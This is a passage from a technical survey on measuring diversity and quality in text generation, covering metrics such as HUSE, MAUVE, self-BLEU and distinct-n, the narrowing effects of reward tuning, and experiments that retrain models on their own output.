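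*Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019) compares several text generators trained on image captions. It scores each generated caption by its BLEU overlap with human captions. With phrases of up to four words, the average was 0.507 for an ordinary next-word model and 0.569 for RankGAN, a model trained against a network that ranks captions by realism. But RankGAN's captions also overlapped more with each other, with a self-BLEU of 0.583, against 0.425 for the ordinary model and 0.489 for real captions. The paper's own measure, MS-Jaccard, compares how often each phrase occurs in the generated and human sets, so it falls if phrases are missing or overused. On this measure, the ordinary model scored higher, at 0.322 against 0.224 for RankGAN.

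### A judge who sees one text at a time

A more perceptive judge would not solve the problem. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) showed why with the task of telling human sentences from generated ones. The same argument applies to the story openings. Human writers use all ten equally often, and the judge knows this but knows nothing about the model. The judge should therefore answer "human" for every opening, because people write all of them. This answer is wrong for every generated text, so with equal numbers of human and generated texts, the judge is wrong half of the time, whether the model uses all ten openings or only one.

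Someone who knew that the model always returns the best opening would do far better. They would answer "model" whenever they saw that opening and "human" otherwise, and would be wrong only when a person had written the best opening, which is 5% of the time.

Hashimoto and colleagues designed a measure called HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) to supply this missing knowledge. They proved that the best possible judge needs only each sentence's probability in human writing and its probability under the model. The model provides its own probability. To estimate the human one, they asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence was and averaged the ratings. On sentences from Reddit, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred.

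A simple classifier then takes 100 human and 100 generated sentences and guesses the origin of each from the 16 sentences with the most similar pairs of numbers. The results give three scores:

- HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate. It is 0 if the classifier separates the two sources perfectly and 1 if it can only guess.
- HUSE-Q, the quality part, is the same calculation with the human ratings alone.
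- HUSE-D, the diversity part, is 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q. It falls when the model's probabilities reveal differences that the ratings missed.

Hashimoto and colleagues applied the measure to a 2018 network that writes news headlines and to a chatbot they trained on Reddit comments.

| Task and temperature | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Headlines, 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
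| Chat, 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat, 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Judged by the human ratings alone, the headlines were much better at the lower temperature. The classifier's error in telling them from human headlines rose from 29% to 46%, close to guessing. When the classifier also had the model's probabilities, lowering the temperature reduced its error from 26.5% to 13%, because human writers used many headlines that the model would almost never produce. Raters found one of these, *NFL's Bills shake up front office*, exactly as typical as the model's own headline for the same story. The chatbot lost less variety, and its overall score fell only slightly.

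These results come from older models, and the size of the drop may be quite different in current ones. HUSE is also expensive because it needs 20 ratings per sentence, and it requires access to the model's probabilities.

Reporting habits could also hide the trade-off. Hashimoto and colleagues found that 14 of 26 papers on text generation at a 2018 conference combined human ratings with a diversity metric such as perplexity or n-gram counts. When papers reported ratings and perplexity together, the ratings almost always came from conservatively decoded text and the perplexity from the model's full probabilities. The model then looked both good and varied, although no single decoding setting gave both. Researchers also pooled answers to different prompts when counting n-grams, so a model with one memorised reply per prompt could still have a high distinct-n.

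### How training on the average narrows the output

Training a model to maximise a mean score can reduce the variety of its output, and the mean score will not show the loss. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyses training in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Suppose a maths problem has three valid solutions. A model that always gives the same one and a model that gives each a third of the time both have an average reward of 1, the maximum. The objective does not favour either model, so which one results depends on how training happens to go.

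Training tends to concentrate probability on fewer solutions. At each step the model generates K answers, and the update strengthens each correct solution in proportion to how often it came up. A solution with a probability of 0.6 comes up about six times as often as one with 0.1, so it gets a larger boost and comes up even more often at the next step. A rare solution may not come up at all, in which case it loses probability to those that do. With K = 8, a solution with a probability of 1% has less than an 8% chance of appearing. In a toy setting with three correct outputs, Lochab and colleagues found that even a model that started with equal probabilities ended up concentrated on one of them, and which one was arbitrary.

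The researchers then added a penalty for using correct solutions unevenly. On five maths benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy stayed competitive while the variety of equations within correct solutions rose by up to 45%, so the earlier loss of variety was apparently not necessary for accuracy.

Lochab and colleagues left out the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model. With that penalty, as Lanchantin and colleagues explain, the best solution is no longer to put everything on one text. It is

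tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the ten story openings start out equally likely, β = 1 gives a mean score of 8.11 and a collision probability of 0.11, so almost nothing is lost. At β = 0.1 the mean is 8.44, the collision probability is 0.47, and the best opening comes up 63% of the time. Developers cannot simply raise β, because that also keeps the model close to a starting point that raters like less.

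*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by finding the model closest to the starting model among those whose average score reaches a set target. The target applies only to the average, so it does not require the model to cover the full range of good answers.

The formula also implies that the probabilities of two answers with equal scores keep the ratio they had in the starting model. If raters scored only quality, this kind of training would, at its optimum, not change the balance among equally good answers.

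### Raters' preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also reward familiarity. They call this typicality bias and connect it to psychological findings that people prefer what they have met before and what is easy to process. Their model of a rater's score is

score = true quality + α × log(starting probability)

plus noise. The starting probability comes from a base model, whose training makes it a reasonable gauge of how conventional a text is. Putting this score into the formula for the tuned model gives

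tuned probability ∝ (starting probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. Among equally good answers the quality term cancels, so the effect is like lowering the temperature for whole answers. Suppose ten openings are equally good, but the base model gives the first a probability of 0.28 and the others 0.08 each. With γ = 2, the first opening's probability rises to 0.58 and the collision probability rises from 0.14 to 0.35, while the true quality of the output stays the same.

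Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more predictable under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in predictability went from one standard deviation below average to one above. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, α was 0.46 to 0.49.

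They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five base models. The preferred answer was the more predictable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

This is good evidence that preference data favour predictable text, but weaker evidence about why. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a clearer answer may also be easier to predict. The four additional datasets do not match answers on correctness, and in one of them, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 supplied the preferences.

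The size of the effect on a tuned model is also uncertain. The regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 in the regression therefore corresponds to 0.57/200 in the formula. With β = 0.1, the value Lanchantin and colleagues used, γ is then about 1.03, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7. An exponent this close to 1 can still matter for long texts. If one of two equally good 200-token answers has an average log-probability 0.4 higher per token, tuning would multiply its probability relative to the other by about ten. But the HelpSteer figures are much better evidence for the direction of the bias than for how much of the narrowing it causes.

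Many scores now come from model judges, which may also prefer predictable text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) cite earlier work in which such judges gave more predictable text higher scores than human raters did. They also tested whether post-training strengthens this preference. Seven checkpoints from two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each judged 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family.

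Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable but hardly changed their judgements. When asked which of two stories was better, no post-trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. Because there were only ten story prompts, an increase of up to about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. So, at least in small models, training that narrows a model's writing does not automatically make it prefer more predictable stories when it acts as a judge.

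Prompting judges to assess creativity instead of quality gave poor results. When prompted to pick the more creative of two texts, one Zephyr checkpoint picked a scrambled version of a story's words over the story itself 87% of the time.

### Scores that do respond

The algebra applies only to scores that rate each text on its own and are averaged over a model's own output. Other quality scores, including other kinds of average, may still register lost variety.

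A per-text score can reflect repetition within one answer, because the repetition is visible in that answer alone. If raters mark down looping text, the mean score falls as loops become more frequent. Generative perplexity, however, can give the same loops better scores.

A score that counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds can register some lost variety. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half of the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both succeed on 50% of single attempts. With eight attempts per problem, the first model solves 99.6% of problems on average and the second still only 50%. For this reason, Lochab and colleagues treat a drop in success over many attempts as a sign of collapse. But the measure does not detect collapse onto one correct answer. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement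 Learning* (2026) notes that training on the best of several attempts also always has an optimal solution without randomness.

Held-out perplexity penalises missing text directly. It is also an average, but it is taken over human texts and uses the logarithm of the model's probability, which has no lower limit as the probability approaches zero. If people use the ten story openings equally often, the perplexity per opening is 10 for the model that also does so, 15.7 for the model that returns the best opening half of the time, and infinite for the model that always returns the best opening.

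Perplexity can penalize a small omission disproportionately. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that an otherwise perfect model that could not produce just one test sentence would have infinite perplexity. Montahaei and colleagues make the opposite criticism, that a model can predict human text well and still give high probability to many bad sentences. Perplexity computed from a model's full probabilities also cannot reflect the loss of variety when text is later sampled with top-p or a low temperature.

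Skobelev and colleagues proved a link between perplexity and collisions. If P is the distribution of human answers and Q the model's, then

|collision probability of Q − collision probability of P| ≤ √D(P‖Q)

where D, the mismatch term in held-out perplexity, covers the whole answer and uses natural logarithms. A mismatch of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1. For long answers the guarantee soon disappears. A mismatch of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens, and the limit is then 1.4, which is no restriction on a difference between two probabilities.

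Training on human answers can bring a model's variety closer to the human level, whether it starts too high or too low. Skobelev and colleagues compared four instruction-tuned models with human solutions to programming problems, using similarity of program structure. The models' collision scores ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, so some models were more varied than people and others less. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the typical ratio towards 1 from both sides. Whether a language model is less varied than people depends on the model and the task.

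Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, took a different approach and compared whole distributions. A generator can make two kinds of error: it can produce text that people would not write, and it can fail to produce text that they would. An average quality score covers only the first. Either mismatch, D(Q‖P) or D(P‖Q), becomes infinite if one side contains text that the other never produces. MAUVE therefore compares each distribution with a mixture of the two:

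R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points with coordinates exp(−c D(Q‖R)) and exp(−c D(P‖R)) trace a curve, where c is a scaling constant, normally 5. MAUVE is the area under that curve. It reaches its maximum of 1 only if the two distributions are identical.

MAUVE is calculated from samples because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts. The calculation converts thousands of human and generated texts into vectors with a language model such as GPT-2, groups the vectors into about 500 clusters, and compares how the two sources are spread over the clusters. If each story opening forms its own cluster, MAUVE is 1 for the model that uses all ten openings equally, about 0.58 for the model that returns the best opening half the time, and about 0.02 for the model that always returns it. Ranking the models by mean score gives the opposite order.

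GPT-2's continuations of web text had a MAUVE score of 0.02 with greedy decoding, 0.88 with plain sampling and 0.94 with top-p sampling. Top-p sampling scored highest because it removes a good deal of nonsense, although it also excludes some human-like text. So a model's MAUVE score can rise while its variety falls, if the gain in quality is larger than the loss of variety.

Pillutla and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.95 between MAUVE and human judgements of how human-like the text was, across eight combinations of model size and sampling method. But their raters compared individual continuations, and Hashimoto and colleagues' argument implies that such judgements cannot show whether MAUVE detects missing text. MAUVE's score also may not change if all the texts in a cluster adopt the same stock phrase, because the cluster may keep its share.

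## Tests of the metrics on text with known properties

Researchers test what a metric detects by building text whose variety or quality they already know and checking whether the score changes as expected. This measures sensitivity, which is whether the score changes when one property of the text changes. It cannot show whether the change matters to readers or to a model later trained on the text.

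### Variety of wording and variety of meaning

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, ran two such tests. In both, a model or a person writes several answers to one prompt, under a setting that controls how varied the answers should be. Each metric's result is the rank correlation between its scores and the setting. The correlation is 1 if the metric puts the sets of answers in the right order and 0 if its scores are unrelated to the setting.

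The decoding test varies temperature in 100 steps from 0.2 to 1.2. Language models wrote sets of ten answers for three tasks: ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing three words of film dialogue. For a story about a fire next door, four of five sample endings at a temperature of 0.25 were *It was a fire*. At 1.1, only one was, but another was the ungrammatical *They co-worker matter how bad the fire was*.

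The content test controls diversity through instructions to human writers. Crowdworkers first wrote five answers that differed as much as possible in content and structure. They then picked one of their answers and rephrased it five times, keeping its meaning. For a question about what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, one varied set included both *Pretty much everything* and *Nothing, really*, while a rephrased set had five ways of saying "not much". Each task had 100 sets of each kind.

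The table compares distinct-n, averaged over phrases of one to five words, with two neural metrics and human ratings. Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and compares the vectors. BERTScore compares the answers word by word, using vectors that reflect each word's context. The human score averages ten crowdworkers' ratings of a set's diversity.

| Metric | Temperature: stories | Temperature: replies | Temperature: dialogue | Content: stories | Content: replies | Content: dialogue |
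|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human judges | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n correlated more strongly with temperature than the human ratings did, but much less strongly with content diversity. The correlations in the two halves of the table are not fully comparable, because the content test has only two settings. Even a metric that separated the two kinds of set perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.87 on that test, unless some of its scores were tied, so the judges' 0.85 on stories is close to the maximum. With the best possible cut-off, distinct-n classified 67% to 77% of the sets correctly and the human ratings classified 81% to 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

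Distinct-n did better than guessing because different meanings usually need different words. To remove this advantage, Tevet and Berant selected 3,000 of 6,000 sets so that distinct-n had no correlation with content diversity. The neural metrics also did substantially worse on these sets, which suggests that part of their success had also come from detecting differences in wording. On replies, the human judges still reached 0.7 and Sentence-BERT 0.6.

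Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a text and not its content, but the evidence for "mostly" is limited. Human ratings of diversity also rose with temperature, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.81, so raters saw more variety. Hotter sampling also produces more broken sentences, and pilot raters had given low diversity ratings to sets that were varied but badly written. The final questionnaire told raters to ignore quality, but that may not have removed the effect entirely. Raters could not fully separate variety of form from variety of content either. When they rated only form, their scores still correlated with the content setting (0.35 to 0.56).

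A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores. On the Reddit replies, a measure of n-gram overlap had a rank correlation of 0.89 with temperature. Its linear correlation was only 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the human ratings, because it was already near its maximum at low temperatures. An n-gram score can therefore rank sets correctly but be a poor measure of how much more varied one is than another.

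The correlation between distinct-n and the decoding setting also depends on the decoding method. On the dialogue task, it was 0.91 for temperature, 0.84 for top-p and 0.61 for top-k. The low figure for top-k is plausible because tokens far down the ranking have so little probability that admitting thousands more of them changes few words.

### Paraphrases and nonsense

Text can also look varied because it is bad. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested 12 metrics on sets of four short sentences that all had to use the same few concepts, such as *dog*, *couple* and *park*. Three language models wrote the sentences. The researchers then reduced the variety of some sets by swapping in paraphrases, and reduced the quality of others by asking for nonsense or shuffling the words.

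GPT-4o supplied the reference judgements. When asked which of two sets was more diverse, it picked the second 87% of the time, even though the researchers had randomised the order. They had it score each set on a five-point scale instead. On 70 pairs of well-written sets, its preferences matched those of linguistically trained people 80.6% of the time on average.

Metrics of form, such as self-BLEU and distinct-n, agreed well with GPT-4o on well-written sets but often gave high diversity scores to nonsense and shuffled text. Shuffling breaks up the phrases that sentences share, so overlap falls. Metrics that compare sentence vectors were reliable on both well-written and low-quality text. But GPT-4o was instructed not to count nonsense as diversity, so the form metrics failed on nonsense partly because of that definition. The human check did not cover the low-quality sets.

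The good result on well-written text seems to conflict with the content test, where n-gram metrics did badly on paraphrases. This is probably because Tevet and Berant told their crowdworkers to vary their wording as much as possible, while ordinary paraphrases reuse many words. Even so, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which self-BLEU, inverted so that higher means more diverse, gave four near-paraphrases about a couple walking their dog a score of 0.593 and a set with more varied meanings only 0.486.

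*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) applies the same approach to whole datasets. One experiment uses documents with topic labels to control which topics a collection covers. Another builds versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, that differ in variety. The paper's diversity metric measures how broadly a collection covers the range of a reference collection. It responded to the differences between the GSM8K versions and tracked the accuracy of models trained on them.

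### Quality scores that reward common phrases

Researchers have also tested quality metrics by making text worse on purpose. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) counted a metric as failing if it did not score the damaged text below the original.

One test used 256-token texts made by joining phrases drawn at random from a list of the most frequent 4-grams in a collection of Wikipedia articles. These texts are meaningless as a whole. GPT-2 and RoBERTa scored them, and the scores were compared with those for real Wikipedia paragraphs of about the same length. GPT-2 predicts each token from the preceding ones, while RoBERTa uses the text on both sides.

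| Text | GPT-2 perplexity | RoBERTa perplexity | Repeated 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real paragraphs | 25.64 | 2.99 | 1.9% |
| From the 10 most common 4-grams | 4.46 | 1.14 | 53.9% |
| From the 50 most common | 11.64 | 2.47 | 19.9% |
| From the 100 most common | 18.16 | 3.97 | 12.0% |

GPT-2 gave all three kinds of random string better scores than real text. The start of each phrase is hard to predict, but its last words are very easy to predict, so perplexity, which averages over all the tokens, is low. The advantage shrank as the list of phrases grew, and with 100 phrases RoBERTa correctly gave the real text the better score. The repeated 4-gram share distinguished all three kinds from real text, which was inevitable because the strings came from a short list of 4-grams. The test supports reporting repetition alongside perplexity, but it does not show that repetition measures quality.

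He and colleagues found no such problem with metrics for translation and summarisation, probably because random phrases match neither the source nor the reference text. They did find another bias in generative perplexity, which can favour text from the same model that is used to compute it. When computed with GPT-2 small, perplexity was 21.1 for text from a fine-tuned GPT-2 small and 24.4 for text from a fine-tuned GPT-2 large. When computed with OPT-2.7b, a larger model from another family, the order reversed, with perplexities of 24.2 for the GPT-2 small text and 17.2 for the GPT-2 large text.

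MAUVE, which compares whole collections of text, can also miss errors, depending on where they occur. He et al. replaced ten consecutive tokens in each paragraph with random ones. With the default GPT-2 vectors, MAUVE fell by 1% when the random tokens were at the start, 7% in the middle and 99% at the end. The metric uses the vector at a text's last token, which in GPT-2 mostly reflects the words just before it. With RoBERTa vectors, the score fell by 96% at the start, 90% in the middle and 96% at the end. The default version might therefore miss a habit of opening every answer with the same phrase, although the experiment used random errors, not stock phrases.

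N-gram measures of quality can fail too. In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) trained a 5-gram model on news sentences. Such a model predicts each word from only the previous four, and the samples were "qualitatively very poor". Yet their BLEU score, based on phrases of up to five words, was 20.67, against 20.73 for the training sentences. Their self-BLEU was 19.73, also against 20.73, so they looked slightly more varied than real news. Counts of phrases up to five words long cannot detect incoherence over longer stretches, even when one count measures quality and another measures diversity.

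### The same failures in diffusion models

These loopholes matter in practice for diffusion language models, which are usually scored by generative perplexity and word entropy. *Open CDLM* tests both scores on collections built from real web pages, each with 512 texts of 1,024 tokens. It calculates perplexity with GPT-2 large and averages the entropy of the individual texts.

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Word entropy |
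|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 15.14 | 5.443 |
| One passage copied 512 times | 6.43 | 5.735 |
| A passage repeated within each text | 4.63 | 5.264 |
| Predictable fragments of unrelated texts | 11.51 | 5.596 |
| A mixture of repetitive and stitched texts | 11.32 | 5.437 |

The 512 identical copies score better than real text on both metrics. In the mixture, two fifths of the texts repeat themselves and have low entropy, while three fifths are random fragments stitched together and have high entropy. Their average entropy is almost exactly that of real text, so the human value is not a safe target.

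Replacing entropy with another per-text score would not solve the problem. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* proves that for any two per-text scores, a generator needs at most two different outputs to achieve any optimal trade-off between the averages. Each possible text can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two scores, and a generator's pair of averages is a weighted average of these points. The best trade-offs lie on the boundary of the region these averages can reach, and every point on that boundary is a weighted average of at most two texts. A generator can therefore achieve the best perplexity for a required level of entropy by repeating at most two documents.

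Measures that compare texts with one another detect more problems, but not all of them. MAUVE detected the copied passage in *Open CDLM*, though its response to other kinds of damage depended on which model supplied the vectors. Franca and Tong tried four generators that involve no training, including the repeated list of common tokens described earlier. Another strings together common five-token phrases, like the texts in the frequent 4-gram test. Its generative perplexity on web text was 60.7, better than the 110.5 of MDLM, a trained diffusion model. But self-BLEU distinguished it from real text, at 0.276 compared with 0.050. A third draws random common words for the first half of each text and copies them into the second half. Its self-BLEU was 0.053, almost the same as for real text, because it repeats itself within texts and not across them. MAUVE was at most 0.01 for all four generators.

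Trained models show milder forms of the same pattern. Of the 12 trained generators that Franca and Tong compared on web text, CoBit-M had the lowest generative perplexity, at 19.3, but a self-BLEU of 0.545. It came last on the average of six measures of how closely a collection of generated texts matches real text. Yet a large language model that compared individual texts in pairs placed it third. Human raters, who compared 35-word openings, placed it ninth, but their ranking is rough because it rests on only 300 comparisons.

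A model can also get good MAUVE scores while repeating itself within texts. In *The Generative Gap Between Speculative Drafter and Continuous Diffusion Language Model*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the diffusion model LangFlow and several rivals that run their main network only once per text. At 1,024 tokens, LangFlow scored far better than the rivals on both main metrics but repeated many more 4-grams.

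| Model | Generative perplexity | MAUVE | Repeated 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangFlow | 50.16 | 0.837 | 7.33% |
| Rival with memory of earlier words | 216.93 | 0.078 | 0.24% |
| Rival that sees only the previous word | 524.79 | 0.010 | 0.03% |
| The same, trained to imitate a stronger model | 262.55 | 0.009 | 1.15% |

Ranking the models by repetition alone would put the least coherent one first. The figures also do not establish that LangFlow's text is more repetitive than human text, because the comparison has no human baseline. The Wikipedia paragraphs in the frequent 4-gram test had a repeated share of 1.9%, but they were a quarter of the length, and the share rises with length. The last two rows are clearer evidence of a trade-off. Imitating a stronger model halved the generative perplexity, but repetition rose, word entropy across the whole collection fell from 7.65 to 6.84, and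 MAUVE did not improve.

Repetition becomes severe when diffusion models write texts longer than those they trained on. In *RangeSWA*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a model called ELF-M at eight times its training length. Its generative perplexity was an apparently excellent 3.84, but 95% of its four-word phrases were repeats. LangFlow failed similarly even at its normal length when each position could draw on only about 256 nearby tokens. Its perplexity improved from 36.2 to 5.6, while the share of repeated phrases rose from 4.9% to 51.1%.

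For this reason, Guo and colleagues report perplexity, word entropy and repeated 4-grams together, and they flag any ELF result with an entropy below 5. Entropy and repetition measure different things. At four times its training length, a larger ELF model had an entropy of 4.50 but a repeated 4-gram share of only 0.4%, so its text used relatively few words but rarely repeated phrases.

Similarly, *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) plots generative perplexity against word entropy, and *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) adds a grammar classifier and a count of repeated n-grams within 128-token windows. *Generative Frontiers* notes that small differences in entropy can produce entirely different rankings, so comparisons between close models can still be disputed even when entropy is reported.

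### How the diversity scores compare with one another

In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib and colleagues examined which diversity scores duplicate each other. They had six instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2, summarise 500 news articles from each of two collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. They scored these summaries, the articles, the articles' opening sentences and human-written summaries. Nobody knew how diverse these texts really were, so they could only test which scores agree with one another and which separate human text from model text.

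The compression ratio correlated moderately to highly with most of the other scores, including the type-token family and n-gram diversity. It is also much faster to compute than scores that compare every pair of texts, so it can substitute for the scores it correlates with. The self-repetition score, which counts 4-grams that recur across texts, correlated only moderately with the rest, and Self-BLEU correlated weakly. A similarity score based on BERTScore barely varied between sources and did not differ between human and model text on CNN/Daily Mail.

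Shaib and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the compression ratio, self-repetition of long n-grams and self-BLEU, always alongside text length. They also favour the compression ratio of part-of-speech sequences, which showed the most differences between human and model summaries.

Self-BLEU's weak correlations with text length and other metrics are weak evidence that it measures something distinctive, because a score that is almost always near zero will correlate weakly with everything. On CNN/Daily Mail, seven of the nine sources had a self-BLEU of 0.003 or less, and the other two had 0.036 and 0.047. Self-BLEU is also slow. For a dataset of about 50,000 instructions, the estimated computing time for self-BLEU and the other pairwise scores was 48 to 800 hours.

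The study's evaluation of the scores is also partly circular, because it favours scores that show journalists' writing to be more varied than model summaries. That expectation is reasonable, but a score chosen for meeting it provides weaker evidence that models are less varied than people. Self-repetition did not always meet the expectation. Summaries by FlanT5, one of the six models, scored as less repetitive than the human ones (3.61 against 3.84), even though they were longer. The study did not collect human judgements of diversity, which could have settled such disagreements.

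Text length affected the ranking of the models. StableLM wrote the longest CNN/Daily Mail summaries, averaging 133 words, and had the highest compression ratio of the six models, at 2.72 against 2.54 for Llama-2. After Shaib and colleagues cut all the texts for each article to the length of the shortest, StableLM's ratio fell to 2.39 and Llama-2's rose to 2.96. A stock opening could explain Llama-2's rise, because truncation removes differences in length but gives more weight to how texts start.

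FlanT5's XSum summaries averaged 21 words, a third the length of GPT-4's, yet had a higher compression ratio (2.67 versus 2.39). Longer texts normally look more repetitive, so in this case length cannot explain the result, even without truncation. The higher ratio points to a real difference in wording.

*SPA* (2026), a study of how to teach models new facts by training them on rewritten articles, uses the recommended scores. To control strictly for length, it takes 105 rewritings of each article per method, discards any under 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100. But it describes a lower compression ratio as more redundant, the reverse of Shaib and colleagues' formula, so anyone comparing results across papers needs to check how each one defines the ratio.

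## Experiments that train models on their own output

Researchers who train a model recursively on its own output can measure both the variety of its text and its ability to predict human writing. If a diversity statistic tracks harm to the model, it should worsen as prediction worsens. In experiments with small models, some statistics worsened as the models deteriorated, some barely changed, and some improved.

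### Six rounds with OPT-350M

Guo and colleagues ran their six rounds on three tasks: summarising news, completing abstracts of papers on language processing, and writing stories from short prompts. Before counting words and phrases, they cut each text to a fixed length, from 20 words for summaries to 150 for stories.

They also measured semantic diversity, which is the average distance between the Sentence-BERT vectors of different sentences, and syntactic diversity, which is the average distance between the sentences' grammatical structures. The table shows all three diversity measures as percentages of their maximum.

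| Text | Distinct-3 | Syntactic diversity | Semantic diversity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human | 70.6 | 4.84 | 43.7 | – |
| Stories, round 1 | 44.2 | 4.23 | 41.4 | 14.1 |
| Stories, round 6 | 38.6 | 1.96 | 42.5 | 2.70 |
| Abstracts, human | 75.0 | 4.52 | 40.4 | – |
| Abstracts, round 1 | 48.3 | 3.80 | 39.4 | 13.4 |
| Abstracts, round 6 | 29.5 | 4.10 | 37.1 | 2.17 |
| Summaries, human | 81.1 | 3.17 | 46.6 | – |
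| Summaries, round 1 | 68.5 | 1.65 | 47.2 | 12.5 |
| Summaries, round 6 | 49.2 | 0.82 | 46.6 | 2.48 |

For stories, distinct-3 fell by 32 points in total, but 26 of those points were lost between the human-written stories and the output of the first model, which was trained on human stories. That part of the loss comes from sampling from a small model at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. Training on generated text accounts for only the remaining six points.

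Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity declined fastest for stories, the most open-ended task. After round one, syntactic diversity had fallen slightly more for stories (54%) than for summaries (50%). But distinct-3 fell least for stories (13%), compared with 28% for summaries and 39% for abstracts. Each task also had its own decoding settings, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the task.

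Semantic diversity barely changed. According to Guo and colleagues, the sentences stayed varied in meaning but fitted together less well. Some of the repetition in the abstracts came from links to code or data. Real abstracts in this field often include one, but by round three the model was putting several into a single abstract.

The fall in perplexity isn't evidence that the models improved. The paper describes perplexity as a check that each model fits its training data, while its results table presents the figures as perplexities of the generated texts. Neither set of texts is human writing that the model had not seen. For stories, most of the fall came between rounds one and two, from 14.1 to 4.41, when the training text changed from human to generated. Text sampled at a low temperature is easy to predict, so these figures cannot show how well the later models would predict human writing.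 The experiment demonstrates a loss of variety but does not test for downstream degradation.

Guo and colleagues also tried two variations on the story task. In one, they used a classifier to score the generated texts for grammatical acceptability and discarded the lowest-scoring 20% before each new round. This made the loss of variety considerably worse, which they attribute to quality filters favouring common, less inventive text. In the other, about a fifth of each round's training texts were human stories that no earlier model had seen, which slowed the decline only slightly.

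### More connectives, fewer questions

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, tracked 17 features of language in five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models went through eleven generations, counting the original. In each round, the current model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens from a fixed set of 32 prompts, and Liu then trained it on those texts. Each round continued from the latest version instead of starting afresh, so changes to the model's weights could build up.

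In GPT-2, the type-token ratio over 100-word windows rose 10%, from 0.89 to 0.98, and the average word became 25% longer. Discourse markers such as *however* and *moreover* became 126% more frequent, and hedges such as *perhaps* 44%. Question marks fell 92%, parentheses 57% and passive verbs 56%. Someone who looked only at the type-token ratio and word length would conclude that the text was getting richer.

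Liu proposes that whether a feature becomes more or less common depends on its structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations it needs. *However* can be added to almost any sentence, while a passive needs both an auxiliary verb and a rearranged sentence. Each extra relation is another point where sampling can produce a different structure, so deep structures appear less often and the next model has fewer examples to learn from. In GPT-2, features at depths 0 to 3 changed by an average of +25%, −10%, −47% and −53%. Across all five models, the rank correlation with how fast features declined was 0.54 for depth and 0.23 for original frequency.

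The pattern holds less consistently for individual features. Exclamation marks have a depth of zero but fell by 99%. Liu attributes this to their low starting rate of 1.03 per thousand tokens, but hedges started at only 1.16 and grew. Depth 3 contains one feature, the subjunctive. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth was 0.37, which is not statistically significant with 17 features. Question marks also didn't decline in every model. In Pythia-1.4B, they rose by 44%, and parentheses rose by 723%. All the prompts were openings of statements, which discourages questions from the start.

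As in the OPT experiment, perplexity improved. GPT-2's fell from 41.2 to 13.1 on its own output. Liu did not report perplexity on held-out human text, so these runs show how the language changed but do not directly measure harm.

### Nine rounds over a grid of decoding settings

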